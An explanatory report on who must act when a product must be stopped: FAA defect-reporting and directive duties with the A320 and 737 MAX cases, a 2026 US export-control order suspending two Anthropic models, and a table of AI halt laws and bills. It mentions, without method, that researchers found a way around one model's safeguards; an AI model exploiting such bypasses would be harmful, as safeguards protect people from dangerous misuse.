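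The FAA also declined to set up an independent body to investigate its employees' safety concerns. It instead offered a new internal reporting system, which had received 24 reports by late June 2008 and accepted 11 of them. The inspector general called this response "unacceptable" because employees would still take their complaints to the same part of the FAA that had failed to act on the earlier ones.

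## What must the manufacturer do if the directive does not bind it?

The manufacturer must report certain faults to the FAA, design a correction if the FAA finds one necessary and asks for it, and give operators the maintenance instructions they need. These duties come from part 21 of the FAA's rules, which covers the approval of designs and manufacturers. They do not normally require a manufacturer to repair an aircraft it has already sold.

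### Which faults a company must report

Section 21.3 of eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* applies to type certificate holders and to companies that build under licence from them. It also applies to companies with FAA approval to make replacement parts or standard equipment such as seats and radios.

Each of these companies must report a failure, malfunction or defect in something it made if it determines that the fault has resulted in one of 13 listed occurrences. They include:

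- an engine failure;
- a fire caused by a fault in a system or equipment;
- toxic gas in the cockpit or cabin; and
- the complete loss of more than one electrical or hydraulic power system on the same flight.

Paragraph (b) covers defects that have not caused harm yet. A company must report a defect that it determines "could result" in a listed occurrence, but only if the defective item has left its quality system, the controls a factory applies before it releases its products. Suppose an engine maker finds cracks in a batch of piston pins. The maker does not have to tell the FAA if the whole batch is still in the factory. But if it has shipped some of the pins and determines that they could make an engine fail, it must report them even if every engine is still running well.

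Whether the FAA hears about a defect can therefore depend on where the quality system ends. The FAA's original guidance on the rule, *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (1970), treated a product as still inside the system if the manufacturer could readily retrieve it. The agency's later guidance, *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010), advises companies to define the system's limits clearly.

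A manufacturer does not have to report an occurrence if it determines that improper maintenance or use caused it. In the 1970 guidance's example, a nut on a fuel line cracks and starts an engine fire. The manufacturer need not report the fire if a mechanic had overtightened the nut, but must report it if the mechanic had followed the manufacturer's instructions.

Manufacturers are also exempt from reporting faults that somebody else has already reported to the FAA, but in 1970 the FAA read this exemption narrowly. If an airline had reported an engine failure and the manufacturer later traced it to a weak design, the manufacturer still had to report the weakness, because normally only the manufacturer would know about it. The 2010 guidance omits this explanation and states that an engine manufacturer need not report a shutdown if it knows that another person has reported the failure. The older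 reading is more useful for safety, because an airline may report that an engine stopped without reporting why.

Foreign manufacturers are exempt too. The FAA relies on their own countries' authorities to tell it about hazards. Read literally, these exemptions all cover only faults that have already caused a listed occurrence, not the defects in paragraph (b). But the FAA treats foreign manufacturers as exempt from the whole reporting rule.

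### When the 24 hours begin

A company must send its report within 24 hours "after it has determined" that a reportable fault has occurred, not within 24 hours of the fault or of hearing about it.

The FAA first proposed a stricter rule, in March 1969, that would have given manufacturers four hours to report a fault that created an "imminent hazard to flight". Many commenters objected that this left no time to evaluate what had happened. The FAA agreed that a manufacturer should first confirm the fault and determine its effects in a preliminary investigation, so the rule it adopted in February 1970 allowed 24 hours. The FAA also dropped the word "imminent", so that manufacturers would not have to decide how close the danger was. Under this version, the 24 hours started when a manufacturer "discovers or is informed of" a fault that could result in a hazard to flight.

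Some commenters wanted to tell the FAA only after they had solved the problem or informed their customers. The FAA refused because it wanted the earliest possible notice so that it could issue a directive if necessary.

The February version never took effect. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, asked for at least 90 more days, and the FAA's *Reporting Requirements for Manufacturers; Failures, Malfunctions, and Defects; Extension of Effective Date* (1970) moved the start from April 2 to July 2. The FAA later postponed it to October 2 and then to November 30. By then it had concluded that parts of the rule were ambiguous. Critics had pointed out that the failure of a single rivet could result in a hazard to flight, so manufacturers might have to report every failure.

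On November 28, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the FAA published a replacement "to clarify and relax" it. The replacement introduced the list of 13 occurrences and the word "determined". The FAA explained that the old wording could have produced reports of unconfirmed occurrences, which would be useless to the agency.

The objection about rivets was reasonable, and the list of occurrences answered it. The change to the starting point is harder to defend. In February the FAA had extended the deadline from four hours to 24 to give manufacturers time to investigate. In November it let them investigate before the 24 hours started, with no limit on how long they took, but kept the full 24 hours, which already included time to investigate.

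Suppose an engine maker hears on March 1 that an engine has failed. The engine reaches its laboratory on April 1, a technician finds a crack in May, and on June 10 the company's engineers conclude that the design caused it. The report is due on June 11, more than three months after the company first heard of the failure. The FAA could argue that the company had made its determination in May, but it would need the company's internal records to prove this.

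The FAA's guidance has never closed this gap. In December 1970, the FAA told manufacturers that they could report before finishing an investigation but did not have to until they had determined that a deficiency existed. Its current list of steps for companies, *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*, still has them investigate an event and determine whether it is reportable before they report it.

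Other US regulators have limited this kind of delay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set time limits for evaluating potential defects in nuclear plant equipment (*Information Notice No. 91-76*, 1991). The limit is now generally 60 days from discovery. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 1974) instead starts its 24-hour deadline when a company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a defect could create a substantial risk of injury, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by not reaching a conclusion.

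Either approach could work for aircraft. A time limit on investigations would be easier to enforce than a test of what the evidence reasonably supported, but the FAA would have to allow more time to explain complex failures.

### What operators and repair stations report

Airlines, charter operators and repair stations must also report faults to the FAA, so it does not rely on manufacturers alone. Section 121.703 gives airlines 96 hours to report certain failures, malfunctions and defects after they occur or are detected, according to ARSA's *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports*.

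eCFR's *Service difficulty reports* (section 135.415) requires charter operators to report 16 kinds of fault, such as a fire during flight, an engine that flames out, or cracks larger than the manufacturer or the FAA accepts. They must also report any other fault that they think has endangered or may endanger the aircraft. Each batch of reports covers a 24-hour period ending at 9 a.m., and the operator has another 96 hours to submit it.

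Operators have more time to report than manufacturers, but much less control over when that time starts. The FAA also requires operators to report even when some of the information is missing, and to send the rest later as a supplement, although in 1970 it did not want unconfirmed reports from manufacturers. The difference is partly reasonable, because an operator reports an event that its staff have seen, such as a shutdown, while a manufacturer reports that its own product was to blame, which takes longer to establish.

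The FAA collects these reports in a central system, described in its *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024). If several airlines report the same cracked part, the FAA can ask the manufacturer about it without waiting for its report under section 21.3. This reduces the harm done by a manufacturer that reports slowly, but only for faults that operators can notice. An airline would probably not recognise an error in flight-control software until something went wrong.

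The quality of the reports also depends on how people understand the rules. Repair stations must report "serious" faults, but in 2017 the FAA agreed with a coalition led by ARSA that "serious" was "not well defined or interpreted consistently".

### Designing the correction

Once the FAA issues a directive, section 21.99, in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, requires the type certificate holder to submit suitable design changes for approval if the FAA finds them necessary and requests them. After the FAA approves the changes, the holder must make the data describing them available to all operators of the product.

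In its public guidance, *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the FAA describes this duty more broadly, saying that the type certificate holder is responsible for developing design changes to correct the unsafe condition and for building the correction into future products. But section 21.99 does not require the company to stock enough parts or pay for the work, and it sets no deadline, so an operator can face a deadline in a directive while its supplier has none.

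A manufacturer still has good commercial reasons to start working on a fix before the FAA issues a directive, as Lycoming did with its piston pins. Customers whose aircraft cannot fly are likely to complain, and some may sue.

Under paragraph (f) of section 21.3, the FAA can also request information when an accident investigation or an operator's report shows that a product is unsafe because of a manufacturing or design defect. The company approved to produce it must then report what it has found and what it proposes to do. If existing products need correcting, it must also send the FAA the data for a directive. Before 2011, this paragraph covered only the makers of standard equipment (Code of Federal Regulations, *Reporting of failures, malfunctions, and defects*, 2011). The rule does not require the manufacturer to issue a recall, a point that ARSA (2023) tests in a training quiz for people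 who work in aviation.

The FAA can go further by writing a special rule for manufacturers, as it did in 2001 for fuel tanks. Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 88 required the holders of type certificates for larger turbine-powered airliners to review their fuel tank systems for anything that could ignite the vapour. They had to develop all necessary design changes and maintenance instructions, in most cases by December 6, 2002. The FAA could extend the deadline for design changes only if the company had finished its review on time and could justify the delay.

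Section 21.4, which concerns aircraft approved for routes far from the nearest airport, is another example. For some of these aircraft, the type certificate holder must propose a solution to each reported problem. For twin-engine aircraft, it must also issue service information to keep engine shutdowns below a set rate. On routes up to 180 minutes from an airport, that rate is one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours across the world fleet.

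These rules show that the FAA can give a manufacturer measurable duties with deadlines. It has done so for particular risks, but it does not normally impose such duties alongside a directive.

### Supplying maintenance instructions

An operator may also need the manufacturer's manuals to do the work. Section 21.50, in eCFR's *Instructions for continued airworthiness and manufacturer's maintenance manuals having airworthiness limitations sections*, requires a design approval holder to give the owner a complete set of maintenance instructions when it delivers the product. The holder must also make the instructions, and any changes to them, available to anyone the FAA's rules require to follow them. This duty applies only to designs for which the holder sought approval after January 28, 1981, so it does not cover many older light aircraft.

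Piedmont Propulsion Systems, a repair station in North Carolina, complained that some propeller makers left the details of certain mandatory inspections out of their instructions and insisted on doing that work themselves. The FAA's lawyers answered in *Request for Legal Interpretation* (2014) that a manufacturer may not restrict the work in this way and must supply the complete instructions to a qualified repair station that needs them for a job. They did not decide how much the manufacturer could charge, but accepted that a fee could be high enough to make the instructions effectively unavailable.

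The FAA's lawyers were less definite about enforcement. Depending on the facts, the FAA could order the manufacturer to comply, order it to stop an unlawful practice or impose a civil penalty. A few months earlier, another repair business, Aerospace Turbine Rotables, had asked how long a manufacturer could ignore written requests before it broke the rule, and which part of the FAA would act. In the FAA's *Request for Legal Clarification* (2013), the lawyers could not answer either question definitely.

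A repair station waiting for a manual cannot find out when the manufacturer will have broken the law, whereas an operator can work out from a directive exactly when it would break the law itself.

### The European rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies more detailed rules on the design approval holder's part in solving the problem. Under point 21.A.3A, in EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*, the holder must run a system for collecting and investigating reports of faults, and must tell known operators how to submit them. If a design or production deficiency caused the fault, the holder must find the reason for the deficiency and tell the authorities what it intends to do.

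When a directive is necessary, point 21.A.3B of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 748/2012* (2012) requires the holder to propose the corrective action or inspections and submit them for approval. The holder must then make the approved instructions available to all known operators or owners. The Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.3B Airworthiness directives* shows that the United Kingdom kept the same duty after it left the EU.

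| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must report | A fault that led to one of 13 occurrences, or a defect in a released product that could lead to one | A fault that has caused or may cause an unsafe condition |
| When the time starts | When the company determines that the fault occurred | When the company identifies a possible unsafe condition |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 72 hours |
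| Investigation | The company reports its results if the FAA asks | The company must investigate a design or production deficiency and report its results |
| Correction | The company submits design changes if the FAA finds them necessary and asks | The company proposes corrective action or inspections whenever a directive is needed |

The European time limit is longer, but it often starts earlier, because a company can identify a possible danger well before it determines the cause. EASA also expects a follow-up within 30 days of the report, stating whether the company has confirmed an unsafe condition, what caused it if known, and whether the aircraft can fly safely in the meantime. A full analysis should normally follow within three months.

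Even so, the company itself decides when the reporting deadline starts to run, because under EASA's guidance it usually becomes "aware" of a reportable event when it determines that the event is reportable. The main advantage of the European rules is that they require an investigation, so a company that avoids reaching a conclusion by not investigating a fault breaks a separate duty.

### The Airbus A320 flight-control computers

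A 2025 case involving the Airbus A320 shows how quickly these duties can work together. On October 30, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots and briefly lost altitude. The crew diverted to Tampa, Florida, where at least 15 people went to hospital.

Airbus identified a malfunction in one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers as a possible contributor. These computers move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. On November 28 it sent airlines an urgent message asking them to change the software or hardware before flying again. The message, like a service bulletin, had no legal force of its own.

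EASA made the work compulsory the same day with emergency directive 2025-0268-E, which took effect just before midnight, Universal Time, on November 29. EASA warned that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the next flight, although they could make a few flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The order that bound US operators was the FAA's own emergency directive, issued within about a day.

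About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, more than half of the A320 family then in service. Most could be fixed by reinstalling an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. Early press reports estimated that 900 to 1,000 older aircraft would need new hardware. On December 1, three days after its message, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification.

Airbus found the fault and supplied the fix, EASA and the FAA made the fix compulsory, and the airlines had to get it installed. The airlines also bore the disruption. Avianca, the Colombian airline, said the fault affected more than 70 percent of its fleet, and it stopped selling tickets for travel until December 8.

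The fix was quick partly by luck, because a safe version of the software already existed. If Airbus had needed to write and test a new one, the same directives would have kept thousands of aircraft on the ground for much longer. It is unclear how quickly Airbus reported the danger. The directive came 29 days after the JetBlue flight, but the 72-hour reporting limit would have started only when Airbus identified a possible unsafe condition, and Airbus has not published that date. The US limit of 24 hours did not apply, because Airbus is a foreign manufacturer and the FAA relies on EASA for such reports.

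### Boeing and the missing 737 MAX alert

Boeing was much slower to tell the FAA about a fault in the 737 MAX. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, known as the angle of attack. An alert was supposed to appear on the pilots' displays when the sensors' readings disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, and most had not.

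Boeing said in May 2019 that its engineers had discovered the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It had decided after a review that the missing alert did not affect safety, and planned to correct the error in a later software update. Leaders of the House transportation committee said that Boeing had known since August 2017 and had intended to wait until 2020 to fix it. Boeing did not tell the FAA until November 2018, about 15 months after the discovery. By then a Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty angle-of-attack sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

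The FAA also considered the missing alert a low risk, but said that earlier communication from Boeing would have helped reduce possible confusion among operators. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the crash. The sensor had also been giving wrong readings on the aircraft's previous flight. Without an alert, that crew could not report the disagreement, and the mechanics had less information for finding the bad sensor.

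Boeing probably did not violate section 21.3. None of the section's 13 occurrences clearly describes an alert that fails to appear. The closest is the failure of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument, but the alert is not one of those instruments. The reporting duty also depends on what the company itself determines, and Boeing had concluded that safety was not at stake. The FAA later pointed to a different problem, which was that the alert was part of the approved design and so had to work on every MAX that Boeing built.

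The case therefore exposes a weakness in the list of occurrences more than in the 24-hour limit. The list suits mechanical faults such as fires, cracks and failed brakes, and it has hardly changed since 1970. A software error that hides information from pilots can be just as important without fitting any item on the list. The broader European wording might have covered the missing alert, but only if Boeing had recognised that it might be unsafe.

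### Penalties for manufacturers

The FAA can fine a manufacturer that reports late. Under section 46301 of the U.S. Code, each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate violation. The current limit for a large company is $75,000 per violation, so one that reported 30 days late could be fined up to $2.25 million. But publicly announced fines for breaking section 21.3 seem to be rare, and the FAA does not appear to have fined Boeing for its delay in reporting the missing alert.

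One likely reason is the wording of the rule. The FAA needs the directive, the maintenance records and a list of flights to prove that an airline missed a directive. To prove that a manufacturer reported late, it must also show when the company reached a conclusion, and most of that evidence is inside the company.

Duties with fixed dates are easier to enforce. A later FAA rule on fuel tanks gave Boeing until December 27, 2010, to submit instructions for fitting equipment that makes the vapour in the tanks less flammable. According to the FAA, Boeing was 301 days late for the 747 and 406 days late for the 757. The agency proposed a $13.57 million penalty in 2012 and resolved the case in 2015 as part of a wider settlement in which Boeing agreed to pay $12 million. The FAA did not have to show what Boeing's engineers had known or decided, because the rule specified the documents and the date.

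## Whom did the US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models bind?

The order bound Anthropic, the developer, and apparently nobody else. It was a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it also cut off Americans, which the letter did not require. The models then went offline on the cloud platforms that also sold them.

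### From release to return

Anthropic released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against dangerous uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

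The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. iClarified's *US Government Forces Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives the time as 5:21 p.m. in Washington. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users worldwide that evening.

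Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes at length. The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

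Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's own list includes earlier government access to its most capable future models and quick warnings about serious ways around their safeguards. The company had also trained a new filter against the technique in Amazon's report. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after almost 19 days.

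### What Commerce ordered

The letter required Anthropic to have a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

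According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce used a definition of "foreign person" that covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore covered a visiting French employee using Fable 5 in an Ohio office, but not an American colleague at the next desk. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, even those working in the United States.

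Anthropic had no licence on June 12, so the licence requirement meant it had to stop serving foreign nationals at once. Such a requirement is still formally milder than a ban, because the company can ask for permission.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* states that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. Anthropic explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", which is believable for a service with users around the world. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. With more notice, Anthropic might have kept the models running for business customers that could vouch for their staff. The exemption of June 26 also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so nobody had to verify their nationality.

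### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, can send one to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a stated item. The bureau does not first have to publish a rule for everyone who exports such items.

The June 12 letter cited two sources of authority. One was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows such letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties"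 if Anthropic did not comply.

Few officials need to approve such a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not formally sign off on "is informed" letters, according to S&P Global (2026).

Four members of Congress from both parties had already questioned this in June. Their letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act, what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and whether other developers had received similar letters. Their questions show how little outsiders could learn from the order. Bloomberg published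 the order on June 16, four days after Anthropic received it, and until then the public mostly had to rely on Anthropic's description.

### Who switched the models off at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through three large cloud hosts. There is no public sign that Commerce wrote to any of them. Such letters are private, so this is weak evidence that none were sent, but the best-documented case, Amazon's, also suggests that none were.

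Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, explained at the launch that customers could use the model through Amazon Bedrock, which runs on AWS infrastructure, or through a separate Claude platform that Anthropic operated and AWS billed for (AWS, 2026). AWS later posted a notice about Bedrock. According to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions, to support compliance with the government's directive. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) dates the notice to 01:26 Universal Time on June 13, or 9:26 p.m. on June 12 in Washington, about four hours after Anthropic received the letter.

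Amazon cut off access on Bedrock at Anthropic's request. Anthropic could presumably cut off access by itself on the platform it operated.

Microsoft had two products with Fable 5. Its subsidiary GitHub suspended the model throughout Copilot, a coding assistant, on June 12. GitHub (2026) told customers that it was acting "following Anthropic's announcement" and did not mention receiving an order itself. Microsoft also offered the model on Foundry, its cloud platform for AI. Anthropic promised on June 30 to restore the model there, so it had gone offline on Foundry too, but neither company seems to have said publicly which of them disabled it. Responsibility on Foundry was already divided. In Virtualization Review's *As Fable Mythos Flounder from Feds Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026), Microsoft says that Claude models run in its data centres, while Anthropic processes the data and is responsible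 for the level of service.

Even less is known about Google. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the arrival of Fable 5 on June 9 but not its suspension. The model must have gone offline, because a later post on Google's developer forum announcing another Claude model promised that Fable 5 would return soon.

The models came back in a similar order, first on Anthropic's own services and then on the hosts'. Amazon restored access quickly, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working there on July 1. Google and Microsoft customers got it back soon after, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

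A host that refused Anthropic's request might still have taken a legal risk by knowingly serving a restricted model to foreigners. None of the three hosts seems to have refused. They had contracts with Anthropic and little to gain from opposing both the developer and the government to keep one model available.

### What customers had to do

Many deployers found out when the model stopped responding. GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, had offered Fable 5 in its chat assistant. According to its incident record, *Duo* (2026), everyone who selected the model on June 13 got an error message, and the failed requests caused high error rates in GitLab's systems. GitLab then removed Fable 5 from its services, and users had to choose another model by hand.

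GitLab had no copy of Fable 5, so it did not need an order to stop using the model, whereas an airline that misses a directive still has an aircraft that can fly.

Lawyers nevertheless told customers to check their own systems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that a customer might have a compliance problem of its own if its foreign employees could reach the models through company software. It suggested that customers:

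- find every direct and indirect connection to the models, including in sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents;
- check model names, aliases and fallback settings, since software might call a restricted model without anyone having chosen it;
- disable or reroute those connections, and make sure that no supplier was still sending requests to the models;
- work out which foreign nationals had had access; and
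- keep records of when access stopped and which model replaced it.

The firm also warned against switching to a replacement without checking it against internal policies, promises to customers and any rules for the industry.

This was cautious advice about an unclear order, and the published descriptions of the letter mention no requirement that customers follow it. Indirect connections were probably the most useful thing to look for, because a company might depend on Fable 5 through a supplier's product without ever having signed a contract with Anthropic. The records would have served much the same purpose as an aircraft owner's.

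### A letter to one company and a rule for every operator

An airworthiness directive follows the product when it changes hands, whereas Commerce's letter followed a company.

| | Airworthiness directive | Commerce's letter of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Anyone who operates the product | Anthropic |
| What is unlawful | Operating the product without meeting the directive | Exporting the models, or giving a foreign national access, without a licence |
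| How others learn of it | The FAA publishes it | From the company or the press |
| If somebody else obtains the product | It binds the new operator | Commerce would probably have to write to the new holder |
| How normal use resumes | The operator does the listed work or gets an alternative approved | Commerce grants a licence or an exemption, or withdraws the letter |

The FAA can also act quickly, so speed does not explain the difference. Even its emergency directives state what is wrong with the product and what will make it acceptable again. Anthropic had to negotiate these points with officials, and nobody outside the talks could tell how close the models were to returning.

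The letter was also narrower than a grounding. Anthropic could lawfully have kept running both models for Americans in the United States, whereas an airline may not carry even its own staff on an aircraft with an overdue directive.

The companies' roles were almost the reverse of those in the Airbus A320 case, where regulators bound the airlines. In June 2026 the government bound the developer, Anthropic, which then asked the hosts to act. One letter was enough because Anthropic controlled access to both models and the hosts cooperated. A letter to Anthropic would not have stopped another company that held its own copy of the weights and wanted to keep selling access.

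### The government's reason and Anthropic's objections

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted much of the legal reasoning but accepted that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis. After the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning.

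The reason fits the scope of the order poorly, since a fear about Chinese and Russian intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off Canadian programmers. The best defence is probably that a spy could get access through a friendly country, which a list of banned countries would not prevent. But the section Commerce cited concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown called its use against every foreign person unprecedented. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter also failed to explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

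Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the process. It argued that the reported technique had exposed only minor software flaws, and that several less capable models, including some from other companies, had found the same flaws in its own tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep these abilities from foreign spies, who could use another model. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and Commerce does not appear to have published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which side is right.

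The safeguard problem also does not fully explain the restriction on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around. Commerce let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, to organisations the department had approved. This suggests that officials cared at least as much about who could use the models as about the flaw in Fable 5.

In a statement quoted by S&P Global, Anthropic said that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said the June 12 order did not meet this standard. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic also complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's concern.

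### Is remote access an export?

Fable 5's users sent text to the model over the internet and got text back, while the weights stayed in a data centre. If providing this access is not an export, Commerce had no power to require a licence for it.

The Commerce Department's earlier opinions are the best evidence against the order. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 its Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. It adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

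For foreigners inside the United States, the argument depends on what counts as a "release" of technology or source code, which a deemed export requires. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the source code.

The government's most promising reply is that remote access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign AI laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. Remote access could therefore let others copy much of what makes a model valuable, even though the weights never move.

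The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. A program usually reaches its users as object code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it, yet the export rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious copying does not matter for software, it is hard to see why it should matter for a model. This is a good argument about the rules as written, but distillation may be a much bigger practical danger than reverse engineering, and Congress could reasonably treat it differently.

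Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary to develop a restricted item. But the letter restricted the two models as a whole and identified no such answers.

If the critics are right, the letter could validly have covered little more than transfers of the weights, and Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving the models from the United States to all its users. The company did not take that risk. It faced criminal penalties if it was wrong, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it was already fighting the government in court over a separate decision to blacklist it as a military supplier.

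### Legion's lawsuit

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington, D.C. to set the order aside; Anthropic did not join the case. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion said the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain ground lost to competitors during the suspension.

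Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. Finally, it argued that the model's output was "informational material", which an economic sanctions statute protects from government restrictions.

The order did not name Legion or require it to do anything, but it covered the company's Canadian developers. Any American employees who lost access to Fable 5 lost it because of how Anthropic chose to comply, so the government could have argued that it was not responsible for that part of the harm.

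No court decided these questions, because Legion voluntarily dropped its case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that without clear rules every company building on American AI "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (reprinted in Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

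Commerce has not given up the power it claimed. Kessler told the House committee in July that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not voluntarily share new models with the government before release.

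## Whom do AI laws and bills bind when a model must be stopped?

Most AI laws and bills bind the developer, though a few also cover cloud hosts or deployers. Only the European Union has a law in force that expressly lets officials halt a general-purpose AI model. Congress has not passed a federal AI law, so the Commerce Department had to rely on export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents but have not given anyone a new power to stop a model.

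Two U.S. House bills, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create a federal halt power. Anthropic is circulating its own draft, the AEGIS Act. The table also includes California's SB 1047, which failed in 2024, because it would have expressly given shutdown duties to companies that supply computing power.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who can order a halt | Who must obey | Who reports incidents, and how fast | Maximum penalty |
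|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; halt power since August 2, 2026 | European Commission | Developer | Developers of the most powerful models, "without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | National authorities | Developer, deployer, importer, distributor and others | Developer within 2, 10 or 15 days; deployer tells the developer and authorities immediately | Same |
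| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in 2024 | A court, if the attorney general sued | Developer or computing cluster operator | Developer, 72 hours | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations; $10 million for cluster operators |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | No new power | Not applicable | Developer, 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million a violation |
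| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No new power | Not applicable | Developer, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | Large companies that run a model and sell access to it | The same companies, 15 days | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee; a sponsor is rewriting it | Secretary of Commerce | Developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them | Developer, 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $10 million a day per violation of an order; prison if wilful |
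| AEGIS Act | Draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Apparently the developer | Developer, time limit not reported; outside evaluators, 72 hours | Not reported |

### The EU AI Act

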